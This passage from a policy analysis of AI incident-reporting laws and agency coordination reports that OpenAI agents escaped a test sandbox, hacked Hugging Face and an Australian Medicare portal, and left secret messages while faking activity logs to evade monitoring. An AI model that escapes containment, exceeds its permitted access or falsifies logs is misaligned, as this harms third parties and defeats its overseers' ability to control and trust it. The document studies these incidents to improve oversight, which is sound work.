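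A developer must report an incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the committee's 2025 analysis, law enforcement can respond quickly in ways that OES may not be able to.

The report can contain very little detail. The form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The statute does not require the developer to name the organizations affected, explain the cause, or describe what it has done since. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

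OES must review every report from a developer. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. OES doesn't have to share reports with anyone, so the Attorney General, the only official who can sue over a late or missing report, might not see the ones OES receives. SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to tell the organization whose systems a model entered. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so the victim of an escaped agent may have a clearer duty to disclose the incident than the agent's developer does.

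The three-way split leaves some gaps. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, so a developer with less than $500 million in revenue could ignore the duty without risking a fine under the Act. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of a critical safety incident. The department's web page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, asks the public for comments on those three terms and tells people to report incidents to OES. No office is responsible for checking whether developers are reporting the right events.

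The public learns little about incidents because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. OES instead produces an anonymized yearly summary for the legislature and the governor. The first is due January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because there are only about five large developers, OES may have to choose between a summary too vague to be useful and one that lets readers guess the company. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences a report will have once OES receives it.

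OES may also recognize a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer could then declare that it would follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule would also violate California law. But the federal rule would not have to require reports to the state, so by recognizing it, OES could stop receiving incident reports from developers that follow it.

### What an emergency agency does well

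Emergency agencies have advantages as recipients. OES runs the State Warning Center, which has staff on duty around the clock and alerts all levels of government to emerging threats, according to a California State Senate (2023) background paper on wildfires. OES takes AI reports from developers and the public through a secure portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The cybersecurity center already works with police and federal investigators on ordinary cyberattacks, so its staff would know whom to call if an AI agent attacked a hospital's computers.

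SB 53 makes surprisingly little use of OES's round-the-clock availability, because warnings of immediate danger may go to any suitable authority and the reports that must go to OES can wait 15 days. To assess those reports, OES needs someone who can read a company's account of a deceptive model and work out what the company has missed, but SB 53 does not require it to employ such a person.

### The first test of SB 53

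In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to KQED, it had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, apparently because it might have the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

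OES did not think the law required a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in its Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An OES spokesperson added that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anybody was complying with the law.

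Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the first three kinds of incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind is less clear. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. The exclusion therefore doesn't cover it, although KQED reports that it expressly does. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that none of this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A reasonable official could accept or reject that argument, and the statute gives little guidance on which is right.

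Outside researchers could not determine what had gone wrong inside the company either. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let METR and its partner, Redwood Research, examine only activity between June 26 and July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. An official with the power to demand documents would not have had to accept those terms.

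Attorney General Rob Bonta does have such a power under other laws. He opened an investigation and later subpoenaed OpenAI, widening the inquiry to other cybersecurity incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On November 16 he sued. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes this as more than the company had disclosed publicly. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

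So the Attorney General's investigation appears to have uncovered dozens of incidents that the reporting system was not designed to catch. The suit relies on older law. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes claims of consumer protection violations and public nuisance, which would also apply to a company that made cars or toys. Because these claims come after the event and a court may take years to decide them, they are a poor substitute for telling an official within days that a model has escaped.

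### Widening the definition

Many people now want California to require more reports, including OpenAI, which opposed SB 53 in 2025 but asked for a stronger law in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations came out on November 18, with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who proposed the national registry (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The recommendations would expand incident reporting, cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and protect contractors and former employees who report problems (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an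 AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). None of this is law yet, because legislators don't return until December 7.

A broader duty would create much more work for OES. Suppose five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, an illustrative figure based on the allegation against OpenAI. If two officials spent two weeks on each report, as in the earlier staffing example, OES would have about 15 reports in progress at any time and would need roughly 31 people to read them. It would make more sense to sort incidents by seriousness. A developer could report within 48 hours whenever a model reached an outside organization's systems, and list escapes it contained internally in the quarterly summaries it already sends.

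### Why New York moved the job to its financial regulator

New York also planned at first to send incident reports to an emergency agency. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to report incidents to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours. The final version of March 2026 keeps the 72-hour deadline but requires developers to report to the new office inside the Department of Financial Services instead.

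The most likely reason for the change is that the office's duties expanded. Under the first version, the division would mainly have received documents and incident reports, much as OES does. Under the final version, the office would also have to keep a register of developers, write rules and impose penalties for missing filings. The Department of Financial Services already does all of this for banks and insurers, while an emergency agency would have had to learn it.

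The department also has experience with companies that fail to report. Since 2017, its cybersecurity regulation has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to report certain incidents within 72 hours. In 2021 a mortgage lender, Residential Mortgage Services, paid $1.5 million to settle charges that included failing to report a breach. The department's examiners know finance better than AI, so the new office will still have to hire people who understand frontier models. But adding a few specialists to an established regulator is easier than turning an emergency agency into a regulator.

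In the same negotiations, New York gave up a broader definition of a reportable incident. The June 2025 version did not require anyone to be hurt. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, the escape or theft of weights, a critical failure of controls and unauthorized use of a model, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version largely adopts California's four categories. California's vetoed SB 1047 had used a similar test of increased risk, and its author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face hack. New York therefore has a better-equipped office but a narrower definition, though the office can use its rulemaking power to make up some of the difference.

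### Illinois, Washington and Brussels

Illinois, like California, has developers report incidents to an emergency agency, but it adds the attorney general as a second recipient. This simple change improves on California's arrangement because the official who can sue sees every report without waiting for another agency to pass it on. The Illinois Act otherwise follows New York's closely, so it probably sets the same 72-hour deadline.

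The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents to its Under Secretary within 72 hours and, where life is at risk, to law enforcement within 24 hours. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports, which would spare developers from writing several accounts of the same event for different states.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". It covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

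- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines for that phrase. A company should send a first report within two days if its model has disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days after a death and 15 after most other serious harm. It should then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. By contrast, a developer could submit California's form and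 never report anything more about the incident.

### One escape under each law

Suppose a frontier model leaves its test environment, enters another organization's computers, and copies some internal files. Nobody is hurt, no critical infrastructure fails, and the damage is far below $1 billion.

| Law or proposal | Is the escape reportable? | Who receives the report? | Deadline if reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
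| California SB 53 | No, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California's November 2026 proposals | Probably | State agencies, still to be settled | 48 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Probably, if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Attorney general and the emergency services division | 72 hours |
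| New York RAISE Act, final version | As in California, unless the new office adds it by rule | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably as in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Probably 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill | Yes, if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk; otherwise doubtful | Under Secretary of Commerce, and attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours |
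| EU AI Act | Disputed | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; five days under the code for a serious cybersecurity breach |

The second column matters more than the deadlines, although the deadlines get most of the attention. Under the three American statutes, an escape of this kind is reportable only if the model also deceived its developer, and the developer is the first to decide whether it did. A developer that decides wrongly, or in its own interest, will probably never have to explain its decision unless someone else discovers the escape.

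### Whether EU law covers research testing

The European answer is uncertain, partly because of the definition of harm. Copying some files may not be "serious harm to property", although it could breach data protection law if the files contain personal information. The code's five-day deadline suggests that its drafters expected companies to report serious cyberattacks by their models, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope.

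The other reason is an exemption for research, and lawyers disagree about how far it reaches. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Most of the known escapes happened during internal tests. A company can argue that legislators meant to exempt unreleased models in a laboratory, because researchers would otherwise need legal advice for every experiment.

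The exemption may not apply here, because it protects only activity before a model's release. KQED reports that the Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, as well as a more capable pre-release model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, so it would be odd if the duties to reduce systemic risk applied only after launch. A weaker argument is that the same provision withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", and an attack on another company's live servers happens in the real world. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial meant to gather data outside a laboratory, whereas an escape is an accident.

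If the companies are right, the law's largest gap is in what may be the most dangerous situation, when developers test their most capable models with the safeguards off. The AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic have let the Commission proceed without settling the question. A company that replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, even if it had no duty to report the incident. The company could still argue that the exemption puts the tests entirely outside the Commission's powers, so a court may eventually have to decide.

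### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how much of the delay a reporting deadline can remove. In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicine. After a government website refused it some information, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

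The delay can be divided into stages using documents released by the Australian government, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order.

| Stage | Dates in 2026, Australian time | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI documented it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
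| Until the prime minister's office and national cyber officials knew | September 10 to September 19 | 9 |
| Until the public knew | September 19 to September 24 | 5 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". The company attributed the 29 days between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A reporting deadline would have shortened only this stage. California's 15-day deadline would have shortened it by 14 days, New York's 72-hour deadline by 26, and the proposed 48-hour deadline by 27. Even with the shortest deadline, the public would have waited about 70 days instead of 97.

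More than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. All these deadlines run from the time a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe that one has occurred, so they don't make a company monitor its agents and may even discourage it from looking. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching back through billions of test and training runs, and a company that had never searched would have had nothing to report. Officials can hardly rely on victims to detect what developers miss, since Albanese pointed out that the Australian government had not noticed the breach either. A law could address this by requiring developers to monitor agents that have internet access and to keep records of what they do.

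The nine days inside the government were avoidable too. OpenAI sent its notice at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday to a mailbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read it until a routine check on Friday afternoon. Staff then took until the following Tuesday to confirm that the weakness was real. A duty officer at an office like California's State Warning Center could have called the agency and the national cyber authorities that Thursday morning.

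An American report might still not have reached the Australian government. SB 53 lists the bodies to which OES may send an incident report, and the list does not include foreign governments. OES could have told the federal government, which might then have contacted Australia. The simplest solution is to require the developer to contact the affected organization directly, by phone or through another channel that somebody is monitoring.

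### What the 2022 cyber incident law got wrong

Legislators who widen these definitions also have to decide who writes them. Leaving too much to an agency can delay reporting. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which President Biden signed in March 2022, requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and pipelines, to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. But Congress left CISA to specify which organizations and incidents the law would cover, and the duty to report could not begin until CISA had done so.

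CISA published its proposed definitions in April 2024. They ran to hundreds of pages with the accompanying explanation and would have covered more than 300,000 organizations, many of which objected. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after the law passed. The 72-hour reporting deadline does not take effect until the rule is final.

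California instead put every definition in the statute, so developers had to start reporting three months after Newsom signed SB 53. Within seven months, though, the definition had failed to cover the kind of incident legislators most wanted to hear about, and OES could only wait for a new law. A better arrangement would put a workable definition in the statute, so that reporting starts on time, and let the regulator widen that definition by rule. New York comes closest, although its office will begin with California's narrow categories and may need many months to change them.

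The 2022 law does more to encourage candid reporting than the AI laws do. Governments generally may not regulate or punish a company using information they obtained solely from its report, and CISA can subpoena an organization it believes has failed to report. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records but does not stop the Attorney General from using one in court, and it gives OES no subpoena power. If California copied both provisions, the Attorney General could still sue over facts he uncovered himself, as he says he did with OpenAI's 80 incidents.

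## Lead agencies and duties to consult

If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the incident concerns cybersecurity, patient care and the safety of the model. In most countries, a different public body deals with each. A legislature therefore has to decide which body leads on frontier models and how closely it must work with the others.

### Which body should lead

In April 2024, four US senators, including Mitt Romney, set out the main options for overseeing frontier AI. Congress could create a new agency, give the job to the Commerce or Energy Department, or set up a body to coordinate existing agencies. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which followed in December, would have put an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed within weeks, but most later proposals use one of the same options.

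A new agency would work only on AI, while an AI office inside the Commerce Department has to compete for the secretary's attention with the census, weather forecasting and trade. Congress could also give a new agency its own pay scale, as it has done for several financial regulators. The drawback is that a new agency takes time to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, even though it took over work from seven existing agencies. Four frontier developers would release about 35 models during a year's delay, at the pace assumed in the earlier staffing example.

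The Commerce Department could start sooner because it already employs people who test frontier models. By May 2026, its testing center had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also points to the concentration of technical expertise there. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips and has long experience writing rules and investigating companies. But the department has also had a legal duty since 1903 to promote American commerce and industry, so the same secretary would have to both help frontier developers grow and restrain them.

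In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing program for advanced AI models inside the Energy Department. In 2023 they had called instead for an independent body to license such models. Their bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to take part in the program and hand over material such as model weights on request. A developer that released an advanced model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

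The argument for the Energy Department is that its national laboratories design nuclear weapons. Their staff have security clearances, supercomputers and secret knowledge of what a bomb-maker would need, so they can test whether a model gives dangerous help. A company cannot fully do this because it is not allowed to see the right answers. But the department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics thought the promotion weakened the regulation, and in 1974 Congress separated the two jobs. The Energy Department now works with OpenAI, Google and other developers to speed up scientific research with AI, so it would again oversee companies that it also needs as partners.

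Both departments have this conflict of interest, so the choice between them should depend on expertise. The Energy Department's laboratories have weapons knowledge that would be very hard to rebuild elsewhere, but a lead body in another department could use it through an agreement. Much of the other work, such as reading safety frameworks and investigating escaped agents, has little to do with nuclear secrets. Commerce is therefore a slightly better choice to lead, provided that Energy runs the weapons tests.

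The White House prefers no single regulator. In March, its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urged Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It would rely instead on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. Taken literally, the recommendation would rule out both a new agency and the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary. In September, Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, made the related argument that a "top-down regulatory regime" applied uniformly across industry could slow innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*.

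Relying on existing regulators works well for many uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, understands how a wrong diagnosis harms a patient, and hospitals already have to follow its rules on medical devices. A shared testing center could spare each regulator from hiring its own AI evaluators. Britain took a similar approach in 2023, when it asked existing regulators to apply common principles to AI. Its AI Security Institute now supplies some of the technical knowledge.

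Sector regulators are well suited to supervising uses of AI, but they are a poor choice for supervising frontier models, whose dangers can arise before a model has any particular use. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the incident involved no medical device, bank loan or aircraft, so it is hard to name a sector regulator that should have been watching. The March framework asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models. But those agencies would only make plans to reduce the risks, partly by consulting the developers, and nobody would write binding rules for the laboratories.

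### Freeman and Rossi on shared regulatory space

Whichever body leads, other agencies will keep some authority over the same companies. The legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi call this "shared regulatory space" in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012). They argue that Congress creates it all the time, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because different committees write different laws. Merging the agencies is rarely a practical solution. It takes years, and the merged agency still has to deal with those left outside. Freeman and Rossi therefore concentrate on four groups of tools for making separate agencies work together:

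- duties to consult, which range from an optional request for advice to a requirement that the other agency agree
- written agreements between agencies, usually called memorandums of understanding
- joint policymaking, in which agencies write a rule together
- coordination by the president and White House staff

They judge these tools by whether they save effort, improve decisions and keep someone accountable. One of their main examples is the 2010 standards for new cars. The Environmental Protection Agency regulated greenhouse gases and the Transportation Department regulated fuel economy, but the two overlap because a car that burns less fuel also emits less greenhouse gas. The agencies wrote their standards together, each contributing knowledge the other lacked, so that manufacturers could comply with a single fleet of cars instead of facing two conflicting sets of rules.

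Freeman and Rossi have less confidence in memorandums of understanding. Agencies sign many of them, but the terms are often vague and courts generally will not enforce them. Freeman and Rossi put more trust in the president, who can give orders to most of the agencies concerned and has a reason to care about the overall result. They accept that coordination takes up staff time in meetings and can let a powerful agency dominate a weaker one.

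### Four legal ties, from weakest to strongest

Statutes connect agencies through a few standard verbs, and small differences in wording determine whether another agency can stop an action or only influence it.

| Tie | What the lead body must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Pass on what it knows, or let others receive the same reports | FRONTIER Act: state attorneys general may opt in to receive reports on the largest developers |
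| Consultation | Ask for a view before acting, without having to follow it | H.R. 9363: the director must consult three departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies |
| Joint decision | Work out the decision with the other body | June 2026 executive order: three departments design the review scheme together |
| Concurrence | Obtain the other body's agreement | Atomic Energy Act: the Energy Secretary needs the State Department's agreement before authorizing certain nuclear technology exports |

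A joint decision can amount to concurrence if the law provides no way to settle a disagreement, because either side can block the decision by refusing to sign. The tie is weaker when the bodies vote or a superior can decide for them. The provision in the Atomic Energy Act is useful to drafters because it combines concurrence with consultation. The Energy Secretary needs the State Department's agreement, but only has to consult the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

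Consultation can be almost as strong as concurrence if the advice is written and the agency has to give reasons for rejecting it. If no written reply is required, a phone call might satisfy the duty to consult. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency that plans a dam may have to consult federal wildlife officials, who write a formal opinion. The agency can disagree, but the Supreme Court recognized in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that these opinions have a powerful effect in practice, because an agency that ignores one takes a serious legal risk.

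The FRONTIER Act is unusually explicit about how weak its consultation duty is. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security before making the finding needed to suspend a model, but the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the Secretary's authority does not depend on the Under Secretary's concurrence. This sentence was probably meant to stop a developer from challenging an order on the ground that the two officials disagreed. The Under Secretary is also a subordinate whom the Secretary appoints. The section does not require the Secretary to consult any other department, so a Secretary worried that a model could help build a biological weapon could suspend it without consulting biologists elsewhere in the government.

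The bill is more specific about who can sue. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opt in can enforce it. For violations by the largest developers, a state must normally notify the US Attorney General before suing. If the federal government later sues over the same violations, the state's case pauses. This lets a state act when federal officials do nothing, without forcing a company to defend itself twice.

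Proposals on frontier AI rarely require concurrence. The closest example is California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the Government Operations Agency to get the expert board's approval for its regulations. Drafters may be avoiding concurrence because it can cause deadlock, which is especially dangerous when a decision is urgent.

### Consultation and information use in H.R. 9363

H.R. 9363, the bill for a statutory testing center, uses several of these ties. The House Science Committee's text requires the center's director to consult the White House science office, the Secretaries of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, and members of the intelligence community, and lets the director choose which other departments to add. The list is sensible for weapons and cyberattacks, but it leaves out the Department of Health and Human Services, which knows most about disease outbreaks.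 It also names no sector regulators, even though the White House wants them to do most of the regulating.

The center's most important early decision would be how to define a "covered artificial intelligence system", which determines what it studies. It would have to do this within 180 days and "in coordination with" the science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Coordination requires more than consultation, but the bill does not define it. The phrase suggests that the agencies should try to agree, though the text doesn't give any of them a veto.

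The bill would also make the center harder for the rest of the government to ignore. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council without approval from the heads of NIST and the Commerce Department. These provisions would help a small center whose director sits several levels below the cabinet, but they would not guarantee influence, since the other participants could still disregard the director's advice. The center's yearly report would have to include information about its consultations, which would tell Congress a little about how these relationships were working.

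Another clause would make the center much less useful to regulators. Federal, state, local and tribal governments could not use information that a company gives the center "to regulate an activity of such covered entity related to such information". The argument for this clause is that developers take part voluntarily, and a company that expected its answers to lead to a fine would give shorter answers or none. The center would also tell the public less than it knew, because it would need a company's consent to publish that company's information.

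The wording of H.R. 9363 protects companies more than is needed to encourage candor. The 2022 cyber incident law restricts the use of information that a government obtained solely from a company's report, but H.R. 9363 has no such limit. A company could argue that once it had given the center a document, no regulator could use the contents against it, even if the regulator had found the same facts independently. A court would probably resist that reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "solely".

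It is also unclear whether the ban covers the center's own test results. If the center finds that a company's model helps with cyberattacks, the center produced that finding, but only by using what the company supplied. The bill lets the director publish some evaluations, which a regulator could presumably read. However, that permission does not mention the evaluations that companies agree to in advance, which are likely to include the most revealing tests of unreleased models.

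This clause conflicts with the best argument for leaving regulation to existing agencies. Under that plan, a shared center finds the technical problems and the Food and Drug Administration or a banking regulator acts on them. If the regulators cannot use what the center learns from a company, each needs its own evaluators. A narrower rule could protect companies from penalties based on their voluntary disclosures while letting a regulator order them to fix a dangerous product.

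### Who runs the June 2026 review

In his June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told several agencies to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen their defenses. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

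| Job under the order | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the tests and the voluntary scheme | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
| Decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA and others in the Pentagon as appropriate |
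| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA |

Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, observe that the order gives the NSA and the Treasury central oversight roles. The Commerce Department's testing center, which already had agreements with all five developers, takes part only through its parent agency, NIST, and only as an adviser. NIST is not among the bodies that the NSA's director must consult about which models to cover. In May, when a White House review was only a possibility, Tom's Hardware reported that it was unclear how such a review would interact with the center's agreements.

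The choice of lead agencies also seems to have narrowed the order's scope. The NSA is expert in breaking into computers and protecting them, and the order's classified tests measure only a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking might therefore not count as a covered frontier model. The Commerce center also evaluates biological and chemical risks, so a scheme it led would probably have used broader criteria.

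The order names no one to coordinate the whole scheme. The Office of the National Cyber Director took on much of the work, although the order makes it only an adviser. SiliconANGLE (2026) described plans for that office to show AI companies a draft in early August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) then reported that reviews would involve various officials instead of a single office or agency.

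Outsiders can hardly work out who is responsible. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds, which models were included or who the trusted partners were. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them, but those reasons hardly apply to a list of which agency does what.

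Responsibility shifted again in the autumn. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, has 120 days to report on AI risks and standards for advanced models. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the group coordinates with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and others. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that the new project did not include CISA, which had helped lead the June scheme. In November Cairncross, who had carried out the June order, lost his job. A person familiar with the change said he lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

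These events give some reason to doubt Freeman and Rossi's confidence in presidential coordination. The president can bring agencies together within weeks, while Congress has gone years without doing so for frontier AI. But the arrangement can change just as quickly, and each change causes delays while agencies and companies work out whom to contact. H.R. 9363 would at least have given the testing center's director a right to take part in the SI Force.

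### How the EU divides the work

Under the European Union's AI Act, only the Commission, through the AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, which are the products that people build with those models. A country can use existing regulators for this, and the Act normally makes financial supervisors responsible for AI systems that banks use in their financial services.

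Suppose a German company builds software for screening job applicants on top of an American frontier model. A German authority checks whether the software treats applicants properly, while the AI Office checks whether the model's developer has assessed and reduced systemic risks. If the American developer also made the screening software, the AI Office could supervise both the model and the software. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the Office solely responsible for most systems built by the developer of the underlying model.

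A national authority may be unable to finish investigating a high-risk system because it can't get the information it needs about the underlying model. In that case, the Act lets the authority send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This requirement is stronger than California's rule, under which the Office of Emergency Services may pass on an incident report but doesn't have to. It is also the opposite of the restriction in H.R. 9363, because the national authority wants the information to enforce the law.

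The division means that developers of frontier models do not face 27 national interpretations of what makes a model safe, and small countries do not each need a team that can test one. It is harder to apply when nobody knows whether the model or the product caused a failure. If the screening software rejects older applicants, the German authority may suspect the model and the AI Office may suspect the software. The 30-day rule covers sharing information between them, but not who must investigate first.

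### How much a second agency adds

Some overlap between agencies may be worth having, because one agency can notice what another misses. The benefit is much smaller if the agencies make the same mistakes.

Assume that each of two agencies catches 70% of serious problems. Each then misses a share q = 0.3. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss a problem is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so together they catch 91%. If the mistakes are correlated, the formula is

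chance that both miss = q² + ρq(1 − q)

where ρ is the correlation between the agencies' mistakes. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when the agencies always miss the same problems. With ρ = 0.5, the chance that both miss is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, and the pair catches 80.5%.

| Correlation | Both miss | At least one catches | Gain over a single agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 91% | 21 points |
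| 0.25 | 14.25% | 85.75% | 15.75 points |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 80.5% | 10.5 points |
| 0.75 | 24.75% | 75.25% | 5.25 points |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | None |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the benefit of the second agency. At that correlation, when one agency has missed something, the other also misses it 65% of the time, compared with 30% if their mistakes were independent.

These figures assume that either agency can act alone. If the law requires both to concur, adding a second agency makes the government less likely to act on a real problem, but it also reduces false alarms. Suppose that each agency wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and that the correlation between the agencies' mistakes is 0.5 for both missed problems and false alarms.

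| Rule | Real problems acted on | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides | 70% | 5% |
| Either of two agencies may act | 80.5% | 7.4% |
| Both agencies must agree | 59.5% | 2.6% |

The right tie between agencies depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Opening an investigation or asking for documents does limited harm to an innocent company, so either agency should be able to do it alone. Requiring concurrence makes more sense for steps that are expensive and hard to reverse, as long as waiting for it is not dangerous.

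### Why two agencies may miss the same problem

Agencies that oversee frontier AI are likely to make correlated mistakes because they read the same documents. If a developer's report leaves out a problem, every agency that depends on the report will miss it, however carefully each one reads.

Two agencies' mistakes can have a correlation of 0.5 even when developers report most serious problems. Suppose that developers' reports omit 17.6% of serious problems, and that each agency independently overlooks 15% of the problems in the reports. Each agency then misses 30% of all serious problems, and the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5. Together the two agencies catch 80.5%, and a third agency reading the same reports would raise that only to about 82.1%. No number of agencies could catch more than 82.4%, because the remaining problems are not in the reports.

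Illinois's arrangement has this limitation because the attorney general can sue but reads the same incident reports as the emergency management agency. In California, by contrast, the attorney general says he learned of OpenAI's 80 losses of control by investigating the company directly. A second agency is most valuable if it runs its own tests, hears from whistleblowers or can subpoena records. A government with money for one more office would usually gain more by giving an existing office its own source of evidence than by adding one that reads the same reports.

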